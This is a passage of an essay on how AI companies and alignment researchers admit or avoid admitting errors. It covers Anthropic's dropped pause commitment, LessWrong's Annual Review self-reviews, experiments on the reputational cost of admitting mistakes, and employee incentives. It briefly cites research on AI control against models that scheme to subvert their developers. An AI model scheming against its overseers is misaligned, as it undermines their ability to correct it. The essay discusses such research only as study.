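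Karnofsky and Anthropic explained the timing differently. Anthropic gave the political climate as one of its main reasons, while Karnofsky wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not new and that the revision was mostly meant to fix design flaws. Both can be true. If politics was the main cause, Anthropic's promise might have been sensible at the time. But if the design was at fault, Anthropic could have seen at least part of the problem in 2023, because when METR first proposed these policies, it discussed the danger that cautious companies would slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead.

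### Was the promise always conditional?

Karnofsky's most disputed claim was that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always included language warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to think Anthropic had made a binding, unilateral promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

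The first part is correct. In 2023 Anthropic set out a procedure for amending the policy, which required board approval, but wrote that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test. The second part is overstated. The 2023 exception was for a global emergency and required consultation with governments, and nothing in it suggested that ordinary competition would be enough. Karnofsky's description fits the versions from October 2024 onward much better.

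Critics also looked at his earlier writing on *if-then commitments*, which are promises to have a particular safeguard in place if a model has a particular ability. One reader quoted his statement that, if needed, a company would delay development or deployment until the safeguard was ready. Later in the same piece, he qualified this by suggesting that companies could include an escape clause for when a rival not following such rules was close to building a more capable model. He had also mostly presented these commitments as a step toward regulation. The written record therefore supports his account of his own views better than his account of Anthropic's policy.

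The most damaging evidence is what other employees said, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several examples. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalled Anthropic staff telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied them to the mast, like Ulysses. He made an exception for Karnofsky, who had been clear and consistent with him. Ruben Bloom, also of the LessWrong team, said that employees told him in 2022 not to worry so much because Anthropic was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. After Anthropic did push the frontier, people pointed to the scaling policy instead.

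These are recollections of private conversations, but one exchange is on record. A critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would actually pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the commitment and suggested that the critic hadn't read it. After version 3 came out, Hubinger explained that he had been describing the policy's conditions, not promising that Anthropic would never change them. That explanation fits his literal words, but the critic had asked what would make Anthropic stop, and the company's power to change the conditions is an important part of the answer.

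### Beliefs and commitments

Suppose two engineers join an AI company in 2023, one because the company forecasts slow progress, which would leave time for safety research, and the other because it has promised to stop if its safeguards fall behind. By 2026 the forecast has proved wrong and the company has withdrawn the promise. The engineer who trusted the forecast has a complaint only if the company was dishonest or careless in making it, but the one who trusted the promise has a complaint even if the company had good reasons to break it, because a promise invites people to rely on it.

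The GPT-2 dispute is about a belief, so the main question is whether OpenAI described its past accurately. Anthropic abandoned a commitment, so even an accurate history would leave open how to judge the change. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company accountable for breaking its word. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the old rules, but argued that it had made future promises harder to trust, including those of other companies.

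Karnofsky wanted people to judge the revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening a commitment. That is the right way to treat a revised belief, but a commitment is meant to hold even when the company would rather do something else. If Anthropic kept its promises only while it thought they were a good idea, outsiders would learn nothing from the promises beyond what they already knew about its judgment. Karnofsky didn't argue for that. He thought changing the policy should take some effort, and this revision had taken about a year.

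He also asked exactly who had promised what, and who had made important decisions because of it. This is a fair request. Critics have produced good evidence of the assurances but less of the decisions. A person who read the 2024 footnote also has a weaker complaint than someone who relied on the 2023 text or on an employee's word. Williams and Freund were less troubled than some observers by the loss of the commitment, partly because of the escape clause and partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they came to think it was better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules without adopting the new reports.

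Nine months after Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments, the reversal was still hurting its reputation. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company went public, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the dropped commitments. In its newsletter *AISN #86* (2026), the center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Some signers want AI to advance faster, so presumably not all of them think Anthropic should have paused.

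### What an honest reversal would disclose

An organization that reverses itself should give readers everything a complete public update contains, from the old view to what it will now do differently. Because an organization has many members and may have made promises, it should also disclose:

- what it and its staff told outsiders about the old position, including anything that went beyond the written text;
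- which promises it is withdrawing, in the same plain words it used to advertise them;
- whether the cause was new evidence, a flaw that was there from the start, or a cost it no longer wants to bear;
- when the people responsible began to doubt the old position;
- who stands to gain from the change;
- which promises remain, and what would lead it to withdraw those too.

OpenAI's account of its old view of AGI meets almost none of these standards, though fewer of them apply because it was describing a belief. Anthropic did much better. It published its reasons, kept a log of changes and described the old commitment in the new policy. Karnofsky went further by admitting that the company had given a misleading impression. But neither he nor the company fully explained what employees had told people. Some readers also complained that the debate had largely ignored the money that Anthropic's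 leaders stood to make.

The timing matters most to people who were relying on the promise. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the new approach in February 2025. Three months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Someone deciding whether to work for Anthropic that summer would have wanted to know that the person leading work on the policy hoped to remove its central promise. However, a company can't announce every internal proposal, and this one might have failed.

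## What does the LessWrong Annual Review get authors to say about their old posts?

LessWrong's Annual Review gives authors a regular occasion to look back at their posts, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose when to explain their reversals. Every winter, users review the previous year's posts and vote on which were the most valuable. A *self-review* is an author's published assessment of their own post, written for the Annual Review.

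### How the Review works

LessWrong's staff open each round in late November or early December, for posts from the previous calendar year. By then a post from January is almost two years old, and one from December is about a year old. Users can also enter papers and blog posts that first appeared elsewhere. Raemon (2024), in *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, set out three phases, which the staff kept for the following round:

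1. Nomination, for two weeks. Users vote on how important each post was, and a post with at least two positive votes goes forward.
2. Discussion, for four weeks. Anyone can write a review, including the author. A post needs at least one review to reach the final vote.
3. Final voting, for two weeks. Users vote again, after at least skimming the reviews. The staff mostly follow the result but reserve some editorial judgment.

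Only people whose accounts are older than the posts under review can vote. A vote of 1 means that a post was good, 4 that it was quite important, and 9 that it was "a crucial piece of intellectual progress". People can also vote against a post. Stronger votes cost more points:

cost of a vote of strength n = n(n + 1) ÷ 2

A vote of 4 therefore uses 10 points and a vote of 9 uses 45. Each voter has 500 points, enough for fifty votes of 4 or eleven votes of 9. The fifty votes add up to 200 and the eleven to only 99, so voters who put all their points into a few favorites have a smaller total vote. LessWrong then gives more weight to voters with more karma, the score users earn when others upvote what they write. Under the scale Raemon proposed, someone with 4,000 karma would count four times as much as someone with 500.

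These rules have changed over the years. In the first round, for posts from 2018, only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote. Later the staff let other established users vote too, but counted the high-karma users' votes three times as heavily, until the sliding scale replaced that jump. In the first round, the staff also hid authors' names and shuffled the posts. They have mostly stopped doing this so that people can sort through the posts faster, and Raemon points out that voters know who wrote a post once they start reading it.

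Winning posts appear on the Best of LessWrong page and take turns at the top of the home page. The staff printed the winners of the first three rounds as books, and have since added artwork to the winning posts' pages. For several years they also paid prizes, partly to encourage thoughtful reviews, which tended to disappear from view soon after people wrote them. Since the round for 2023 posts, reviews with at least 10 karma have appeared beside the winning posts, so readers can see serious objections without searching for them.

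*Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026) gives the figures for the latest completed round, which ended in February 2026:

| Stage | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Published in 2024 | 4,826 | 100% |
| Nominated | 671 | 14% |
| Reviewed, with a positive vote total | 196 | 4% |
| Chosen for Best of LessWrong | 50 | 1% |

Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith came first and had six posts in the top 50. The round for 2025 posts does not appear to have opened by 5 December 2026, although all seven earlier rounds had opened by 5 December of their respective years.

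### Why wait a year?

LessWrong describes the Review as "kind of like our site's peer review process". Journal reviewers usually read a paper before publication, when they can check its reasoning but can't know whether its ideas will prove useful. LessWrong wants users to reassess posts once the hype has faded and flaws have had time to surface. Psychology's replication crisis is a good argument for a second look. Many published findings failed when other researchers repeated the experiments, though most of those findings had already passed peer review.

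*The 2024 LessWrong Review* (2025), which announced the latest round, makes the case more bluntly under the heading "Are we full of bullshit?" Mathematicians can check a proof, and physicists can often refute a theory with a repeatable experiment, but most ideas on LessWrong face no such test. Alignment researchers can run good experiments on today's models without learning much about whether a future AI will kill everyone. The announcement therefore asks users to check whether the posts that once excited them still make sense. If a popular idea turned out to be wrong, it asks them to consider whether anyone could have caught the mistake at the time, using a method that wouldn't also have rejected the good ideas. That condition matters because it is easy in hindsight to invent a rule that would have avoided one particular error. The question is close to Karnofsky's distinction between being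 wrong and being mistaken.

Raemon is more interested in what the voting leads people to do than in the list of winners. The hope is that users will spend two months arguing about how ideas fit together and writing publicly about how their views have changed. The staff debate every year whether this is worth the time, and the person who announced the latest round was one of the more skeptical.

### From endorsement to repudiation

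LessWrong notifies authors when their posts become finalists and suggests questions such as "Do you still endorse this?" Authors' answers about their alignment posts have ranged from full endorsement to repudiation, though endorsements are much easier to find. LessWrong publishes no figures on how many posts receive a self-review.

In a self-review, a Redwood Research co-author was "very proud" of a 2023 paper on *AI control*, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its developers. The co-author noted that other researchers and AI companies had built on the paper, and that control had become one of the main strategies against scheming AI. This adoption is good evidence that the paper was influential, but weaker evidence that the strategy will work.

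An author can also stand by a post after giving up the research behind it, so a favorable review can leave out a larger change of mind. In 2022 a team at Redwood published *causal scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of what a neural network is doing. A year later one team member called it a solid contribution and said it was mainly valuable for producing negative results about interpretability. Those results had led the team to abandon interpretability work within months.

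Zack Davis wrote a series of dialogues in which a character called Simplicia doubts the usual case for pessimism about alignment. In a self-review, he said he gave her a fool's name to make it clear that he was exploring ideas and not "staking my reputation on 'heresy'". Readers may therefore have underestimated how seriously he took her doubts.

**Endorsement with corrections.** Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) tells a year-by-year story of AI progress. He reviewed it shortly after ChatGPT's release and still thought it was great. He had become a bit less worried about AI propaganda but was "not sure why", and suggested that he might just be in a more optimistic mood. He had also felt mildly bad about how much of the story concerned chatbots, until he saw how people received ChatGPT.

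The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn was more systematic. In 2021 they had explained EfficientZero, an AI system that learned to play Atari games from unusually little practice, and predicted that a more efficient system would soon overtake it. Just over a year later, EfficientZero still held the record. 1a3orn marked the prediction wrong, even though its longest deadline hadn't passed, because they had expected a clear improvement early in that period.

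Vanessa Kosoy reviewed her 2021 theory of how an agent could reason about a physical world it is part of. She thought the post was still largely up to date. The strongest objection, in her view, was that one of the theory's principles seemed to conflict with what people want. She hadn't found a solution without unwelcome consequences, and had made little progress on the theory's open problems.

Turner rewrote his 2019 post on power-seeking for the Review. Another author wrote a self-review by answering a list of questions, including one about what they would change, which came with the note "Consider actually changing it." Rewriting a post helps new readers, but it makes it harder to check what the post originally said unless the old version remains easy to find.

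In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which argued that the field was giving interpretability too much priority. In his self-review he was still very happy to have written it, but said some of its claims were now incorrect. He had become more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, though he thought they still had big problems. He still defended the post's view of what the field should prioritize.

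A 2024 post on evolution and alignment got a harsher review from its own author, who called it "a badly written post" that had deserved the pushback it got. The author kept the underlying idea and tried to state it more clearly.

**Repudiation.** Kokotajlo's 2019 post *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* argued that even if AI improves gradually, one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), meaning a large enough lead to dominate the world. In January 2021 he reviewed the post and recommended leaving it out of that year's selection. He explained an important flaw that he had found in one of its key arguments a few months after publication, and set out an improved version of the argument.

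### When a year isn't long enough

Segerie wrote his self-review in the round for 2023 posts, which ended in early February 2025. The next month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, which made his original doubts look better supported than his correction.

Others were mistaken too. A year before Segerie's round, a coauthor of an early report on sparse autoencoders had reviewed it. The coauthor guessed that the report had brought progress forward by 0.1 to 4 months, and expected the method to be central to the field for the foreseeable future, but added that this was "not very foreseeable". In Segerie's round, another reviewer called sparse autoencoders one of the most important recent developments in the field.

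Even after DeepMind's results, these reviewers were still right that the method had shaped the field's research. But LessWrong reviews a post once, at a set time, and then keeps displaying the verdict. A second review after five years would be more informative for research whose value takes longer to become clear.

### Posts that escape review

Of the 4,826 posts from 2024, 4,155 weren't nominated. Many were probably minor or only briefly relevant, but some may have contained mistakes that their authors could usefully have explained. People are unlikely to nominate a post whose argument failed and was forgotten, so its author isn't invited to discuss it. Psychology's Loss-of-Confidence Project, by contrast, specifically asked researchers for findings they no longer trusted.

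This gap matters less for influential errors, because people remember the posts that contained them. One commenter on *The 2024 LessWrong Review* still wanted an "anti-review", a search for posts that were widely loved but turned out to be false or badly confused. The commenter compared the current process to how people often fail the Wason selection task, a psychology experiment, by looking for cases that fit a rule and neglecting cases that could refute it.

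A defender of the process replied that anyone can already find such posts by looking for many upvotes and a poor result in the Review. The defender saw no need to examine a post thoroughly if everyone knows it was a fad. But a post can also do badly because it covered passing news or because later work replaced it. Newcomers may not know which posts the regulars have stopped believing, and this approach never requires the author to say what went wrong.

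The nomination rules also discourage some criticism. A post needs a review to reach the final vote, so a critic who writes the first one helps the post qualify. For now, a tactical critic would do better to wait until someone else has praised the post. Another commenter suggested letting reviewers mark a review as critical so that it wouldn't count toward this requirement.

A post needs a review to move to the next phase, so authors can help their own posts advance by reviewing them. One author said they were reviewing their post, which wasn't about AI, because nobody else had. They then described how proud they were of its craftsmanship. A self-review written to help a post advance is likely to stress its strengths, though there is nothing dishonest about this.

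Even without that rule, authors review their work just before other people vote on it. Kokotajlo gave up a chance at lasting publicity when he recommended against his own post. By Shields's standard, that makes his repudiation better evidence of sincerity than an endorsement would have been. The endorsements may be just as sincere, but readers have less evidence of it. Selection also makes endorsements more common without any insincerity, since users mostly nominate posts they still like, and authors have less reason to disown those.

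### What other reviewers add

Reviews by other people partly correct for an author's bias. The Best of LessWrong presents the paper on AI control alongside an objection from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who argues that scheming by early AGI is only a small part of the danger and that the harder problem is getting such systems to work out how to align superintelligence. Readers of only the authors' account of the paper's influence would miss this disagreement about what control can achieve.

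Authors and critics can also disagree about what a post said. *Simulators*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer janus, describes language models as systems that simulate many different characters, and argues against treating them as agents with their own goals. In a self-review, janus said the post mostly made obvious points and that people who found it controversial had usually misunderstood it. Another reviewer thought its core thesis was wrong and had seen many people draw confident, false conclusions from it. A third had found it underwhelming at first, but later valued having a name for something they already half knew. Even if janus was right about what the post said, the other reviews give evidence of how it affected readers, which an author can't easily provide.

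Some reviewers noticed weaknesses that became important later. In the round for 2020 posts, one reviewer called Cotra's biological anchors report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines, but worried that the computation needed for transformative AI might fall faster than she projected. Her assumption of slow algorithmic progress did turn out to be her biggest error, and the reviewer raised the problem months before she first revised her forecast.

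In 2023 Hubinger defended responsible scaling policies in a post titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. A reviewer later found the post mostly reasonable, but objected that it hadn't said how unlikely voluntary commitments were to make AI companies pause until they reached a broadly reasonable level of safety. The reviewer thought regulation was needed. A little over a year after the review, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

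Retrospectives go through the Review too, and reviewers sometimes question their account of the past. According to a 2022 post, MIRI's researchers used to talk so much about AI that improves itself mainly to answer people who doubted that AI could ever far exceed human abilities, and they hadn't considered self-improvement especially likely. One reviewer thought this was somewhat inaccurate.

Another reviewer compared a retrospective with what its authors did next. In early 2023 the team behind LessWrong closed the shared offices it ran for people working on AI safety and related causes, partly because it feared the offices might be doing more harm than good. By early 2025 it was prioritizing Lighthaven, its event venue in Berkeley. The reviewer asked whether Lighthaven wasn't basically a grander version of the offices, and what had changed. There may be a good answer, but the question was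 a fair way to check whether the team had acted on its stated doubts.

These reviews vary widely in effort. One reviewer spent about eight hours on a paper about detecting what language models believe. Another admired the "mysterious Mona Lisa smile" in a photograph of an elephant seal and gave the post a 4. Not every reviewer is independent. One began by disclosing that the idea they were praising was a Redwood Research output.

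## What does admitting an error cost, and what does it gain?

Kokotajlo gave up some publicity when he asked LessWrong's voters to pass over his post, but he may have gained some trust. Psychologists have tried to measure this trade-off among scientists. On average, people think better of a scientist who admits a known error than of one who denies it. It is less clear whether a researcher gains by volunteering an error nobody has noticed. Alignment researchers may also have salaries and company shares to lose.

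### Experiments on reputation

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, gave 281 published scientists, most of them psychologists, a story in which another laboratory had twice failed to reproduce a finding, either their own or someone else's. In half of the stories, the original scientist wrote online that "it looks like I was wrong about the effect". In the other half, the scientist questioned the new study and stood by the finding. Participants answered 15 questions, such as whether they would suspect questionable research practices or avoid working with the scientist. The combined score runs from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more damage to the scientist's reputation.

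| | Admitted the error | Stood by the finding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging another scientist | 2.09 | 2.38 | 2.24 |
| Imagining themselves | 2.85 | 2.90 | 2.87 |

Scientists judging someone else saw less damage when that person admitted the error. Those imagining their own error expected more damage overall and expected an admission to make almost no difference. They also tended to think an admission would make colleagues suspicious of their other work, but observers tended to be less suspicious after one.

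Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the damage, but the wording of the questions may explain part of the gap. People who imagined themselves in the situation predicted what "other scientists would" think, while observers reported what "I would" think. Observers may like to think they are more forgiving than their colleagues. Many participants also came from Twitter, where supporters of replication may be unusually common.

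Being wrong in public hurts a researcher's reputation. Ashburn-Nardo, Moss-Racusin and colleagues (2022), in *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology*, had working adults and students read a news article about an attempt to repeat a psychologist's study. Both groups thought much worse of the psychologist if the attempt failed than if it succeeded. Part of that difference may be extra credit for a success, but an earlier study they cite included a neutral comparison and still found that a failure lowered people's opinion of the researcher's ability and ethics. Admitting the error probably reduces this damage without undoing it.

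In both experiments the error had already come to light. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) tested what the public thinks of a researcher who volunteers a doubt. Its two studies had 702 participants in total, recruited in German through mailing lists and social networks.

In the first study, 337 people read a made-up interview with a psychologist. Without being asked, he said either that he now doubted one of his old findings because the study had weaknesses, or that he had no doubts and the study had no weaknesses. He also said whether he would adopt none, some or many of the reforms being discussed in psychology, such as sharing data openly. Expressing doubt made him seem more honest and well-meaning, but it had no significant effect on how expert he seemed or how credible people expected his future work to be. His attitude to reform mattered far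 more. On a six-point scale, his credibility averaged about 2.9 if he rejected the reforms and over 4.2 if he promised to adopt some of them. Promising to adopt many made him no more credible than promising to adopt some.

The second study, with 365 people, added a version in which the researcher expressed neither doubt nor certainty. His average rating for honesty and goodwill was 5.00 if he expressed doubt, 4.79 if he said nothing either way, and 4.23 if he insisted that his finding was definite. The difference between the first two ratings was not statistically significant, so only insisting on certainty hurt his rating compared with silence. A researcher with an old, mistaken forecast that nobody is discussing therefore has little incentive to admit the error, because keeping quiet would serve them about as well. This is why efforts like the Loss-of-Confidence Project depend on volunteers.

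Altenmüller and colleagues cite an earlier study whose setting is closer to a forum. In it, a science blogger who admitted to overgeneralizing some results seemed more honest and benevolent than one who didn't, but also less expert. Altenmüller and colleagues suggest that the researcher in their own study avoided seeming less expert because he attributed his doubts to better knowledge of methods, whereas the blogger seemed to be correcting a careless mistake.

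### What happens to real scientists

The participants in these experiments were mostly reacting to imaginary people, and they had no grant to award or rival theory to defend. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) studied real consequences by tracking citations to authors who had retracted a paper. It compared each author's earlier papers with papers by other people that had previously been cited at a similar rate.

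When someone else had reported the error in a retracted paper, its authors' earlier papers received 6.9% fewer citations a year than the comparison papers. The average author had about 26 earlier papers, so the total loss was roughly 2.4 citations a year, not much less than the 2.9 lost by the retracted paper itself. Authors who had reported the error themselves had no significant loss of citations to their earlier work, although the retracted paper lost over 80% of its citations in the long run in both cases.

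Only 22% of the retractions were self-reported, and those errors may have been more innocent, since someone who has made up data is unlikely to tell the journal. As Lu and colleagues acknowledge, readers may have forgiven these authors because of the kind of error they made rather than because they admitted it, so the reward for honesty may not be as large as it looks.

Alignment researchers rarely face a retraction, because they publish so many of their claims in blog posts. Failed replications may be a better comparison. *Self-correction in science*, a study of retractions and citations, notes that these seem to have little or no effect on citations. If the same is true of forum posts, a researcher whose idea has been discredited loses little by waiting for people to forget it.

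### Why consistency can still pay

An audience that dislikes denial may still prefer people who never need to change their minds. Economists study this with signalling models, in which people act partly to influence what others think of their ability. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) describes a manager who wants to look like a fast learner. At first he exaggerates what he knows, because a bold move suggests that he has good information. Later he becomes too reluctant to change course, because a change suggests that his earlier information was bad.

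Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, used a simpler model with two kinds of people. To put numbers on it, suppose half of all forecasters are experts who know from the start whether AI progress will be fast or slow. The other half are amateurs, whose first judgment is right 60% of the time. A year later the amateurs get new evidence, which points the right way 80% of the time. It conflicts with their first judgment whenever exactly one of the two is right:

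(0.6 × 0.2) + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.12 + 0.32 = 44%

In those cases the new evidence is right 73% of the time (0.32 ÷ 0.44), so an honest amateur should switch. But experts never switch, so anyone who does must be an amateur. If all the amateurs are honest, the chance that someone who sticks to their first view is an expert is

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.56) ≈ 64%

Now suppose an amateur cares equally about being right and about passing for an expert, and counts each as worth one point. When the evidence conflicts, the amateur can expect:

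- from switching, 0.73 + 0 = 0.73 points;
- from sticking to the old view, 0.27 + 0.64 = 0.91 points.

The amateur does better by defending a view that is probably wrong. If every amateur reasons this way, the chance that a consistent forecaster is an expert falls back to 50%, so consistency no longer helps anyone tell experts from amateurs. Sticking with the original view is still worth 0.77 points, so nobody has a reason to switch. About one forecaster in five then publicly defends a view they privately think is wrong.

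Falk and Zimmermann found a similar pattern in the laboratory. Participants estimated how many times the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts, knowing that the answer was the same for both. Other participants then chose one of two estimators for a further task, and knew only how far apart each person's estimates had been. Three quarters chose the more consistent person. The estimators anticipated this, and their two estimates were 17 apart on average, compared with 54 in a group that nobody would choose from. In that second group, the more consistent people were also more accurate, but consistency was not significantly related to accuracy among those competing to be chosen.

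In another experiment, people guessed the number of peas in a bowl and then saw the average guess of an earlier group, which was a useful hint. People who had already shown the experimenter their guess used the hint less than people who hadn't, and earned less money as a result. They had committed to a guess in front of only one person, while a researcher who publishes a median forecast commits to it in front of everyone who reads it.

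### When early evidence is poor for everyone

The penalty for switching in the forecasting example depends on experts knowing the answer from the start. Suppose their first judgment is no better than an amateur's, but their new evidence is right 95% of the time. Honest experts would then switch 41% of the time and honest amateurs 44%. Someone who switched would have a 48% chance of being an expert, almost the same as before they gave any forecast.

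A reversal can be a sign of ability. *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change* (Li, 2007) models advisers whose information improves between a first and a second report. Able advisers start with better information, and it may also improve faster. A mediocre adviser trusts the new information less, and may gamble on repeating the first answer because being right twice earns the biggest reward. Able advisers are more willing to switch, so those who change their minds can be the more talented group. This happens when mistakes have serious consequences and clients will pay far more for an excellent adviser than for an average one. If mediocre advisers' information improves faster, however, everyone has an incentive to repeat their first answer, and the second report becomes useless.

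Alignment seems closer to the case in which everyone starts out badly informed, because even the best early researchers had so little evidence. Readers therefore have little reason to think less of someone for reversing a view from that time. In Karnofsky's terms, admitting to having been "wrong" should do little harm to an author's reputation, but admitting to having been "mistaken" reflects on their judgment. This gives authors a reason to attribute a change of mind to new evidence, even when the real problem was a bad argument.

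Researchers can also prolong a failing agenda to protect their reputations. In *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, Halac and Kremer point out that a manager who learns privately how a project is going may put off quitting if admitting failure would hurt his reputation. Alignment researchers could easily behave the same way, since outsiders often can't tell whether an agenda is failing. MIRI, however, admitted that its private research push had largely failed.

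### Pay, shares and exit agreements

Some of the incentives for people at AI companies are written into agreements. In 2024, Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that the agreements OpenAI gave departing staff banned them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the ban existed, as quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Business Insider, citing Vox, reported that OpenAI told one former employee that not signing "could impact your equity".

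Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so. He admitted that its exit documents had contained a provision about canceling equity, and said he hadn't known about it. Kokotajlo left OpenAI that April and refused to sign, though he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. A post on the EA Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, accuses Anthropic of putting similar clauses in its severance agreements and of backing down only after people criticized OpenAI for the practice.

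Current employees face subtler pressures. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith explains that he agreed on rules for his public writing in advance. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he can otherwise write freely if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expected some informal social pressure.

Carlsmith also worried that the job could change what he believed, as well as what he was willing to say. He mentioned the risks of being in an echo chamber, coming to rely on a certain salary, and holding shares that would make him reluctant to harm the company's commercial success. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave, and felt lucky to have published many of his core views before he joined. Readers can compare those earlier writings with what he says later. He took these pressures seriously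 enough to plan around them, but that doesn't show that they have changed anyone's views.

Giving up money can make a statement more credible. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He said he no longer had anything to gain from talking up the company's valuation. This was a serious sacrifice because Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Fortune (2026).

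Coxon was announcing his resignation, not retracting a belief, but Shields's argument about sincerity applies to both. Coxon's sacrifice makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing for Anthropic, though it is much weaker evidence that he is right. He had also been at Anthropic for only four months and still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

Employees can speak out without resigning. The State of AI reports that the day after Coxon's announcement, Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors about three weeks later. His statement is good evidence that a financial stake doesn't always keep people quiet. But Hubinger said many of his colleagues shared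 his worry. It might be harder for an employee to announce that the company's main safety research had failed, or that they no longer thought AI was dangerous.

### Funding and the fear of a race

The evidence about funders consists mostly of recollections. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on views like those in reports by Cotra and Carlsmith. Cotra's report gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, and Carlsmith's put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. Yudkowsky understood that MIRI should argue for funding on those premises. If so, an applicant who had come to expect AI much sooner, or to think it much more dangerous, had a reason to play down the change.

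A former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which had Open Philanthropy funding, replied with a different memory. When the researcher once asked someone at Open Philanthropy for their view on a question, the person declined to answer because they didn't want grantees to fit their views to the funder's. The researcher found this frustrating. They agreed that some communities deferred to Open Philanthropy a great deal, but guessed that this was more because of its reputation for good thinking than its money.

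Researchers need money, and Open Philanthropy is an important source of it. The idea that anyone hid a change of mind to get a grant is conjecture, and neither recollection includes an example. The agreement between funders and researchers could instead come from *deference*, which means adopting a view because someone else holds it.

Another commenter in the discussion described a private talk in 2018, hosted by roughly two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or regarded as senior advisers on AI. As the commenter remembers it, the hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared that if they were open about their thinking, others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was very risky.

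This is one person's recollection, published seven years later, of an event whose hosts and details the commenter felt unable to disclose, so it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy had a policy of secrecy. Davidson's report implied shorter timelines than Cotra's, and the former Center for Human-Compatible AI researcher considered a related suspicion that Open Philanthropy had held it back until ChatGPT made such views respectable. The report appeared two months after ChatGPT, and the researcher thought a large, dysfunctional organization could hardly have noticed the change in mood, reversed its policy and prepared the report for publication in that time.

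If the account of the 2018 talk is accurate, though, it describes an unusual incentive. Most of the pressures in this section tempt people to protect themselves, whereas the fear of starting a race can silence someone who is willing to look foolish and has no money at stake, because they think speaking would do harm. That fear may be justified, but secrecy also protects a forecast from criticism, since someone who privately expected AI by 2030 and was wrong would never have to admit it. Outsiders can't tell whether a person is staying silent to prevent harm or to avoid criticism.

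### Followers and forum votes

Some people in the field are known to the public for a single claim. Yudkowsky and Soares put their conclusion in the title of their book, and AI 2027 has a date in its name. If such people adopted a more moderate view, they might well lose readers, donors and invitations, but it is hard to know whether this risk affects what they say. Kokotajlo, at least, kept revising his median forecast after AI 2027 appeared, and suffered for it when some of the press exaggerated the change.

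LessWrong's habit of praising people who change their minds may offset some of these drawbacks. None of the experiments tested a community like that. The closest was Fetterman and Sassenberg's group of scientists, many of whom probably sympathized with the replication movement, and even they didn't expect an admission to do much for their own reputations. LessWrong readers may also give more praise to researchers who become more worried about AI than to those who become less worried, because many readers are worried themselves. Comparing the votes on such posts wouldn't settle this, because the posts also differ in quality.

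## What can alignment researchers learn from psychology's replication crisis?

In the 2010s, psychologists found that many published results didn't hold up when others repeated the studies, and individual researchers had to decide whether to say anything about their own work. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Loss-of-Confidence Project Aims to Foster Culture of Self-Correction*, one group repeated 100 well-known experiments and reproduced only 39 of the results. Another reproduced 13 of 21 results from studies in *Science* and *Nature*.

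Many of the original studies had too few participants. Researchers had also engaged in *p-hacking*, which means analyzing data in different ways and reporting whatever looks significant. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Someone who tests 20 independent effects, none of them real, still has a good chance of getting at least one significant result:

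1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Readers who see only that result can't tell that the other tests failed.

### Carney and the power poses

In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that people who adopted dominant postures had more testosterone and less of the stress hormone cortisol, and were more willing to take risks. Cuddy made "power posing" famous in a TED talk that tens of millions of people watched. In 2015 another team, with four times as many participants, reported no effect on hormones or behavior.

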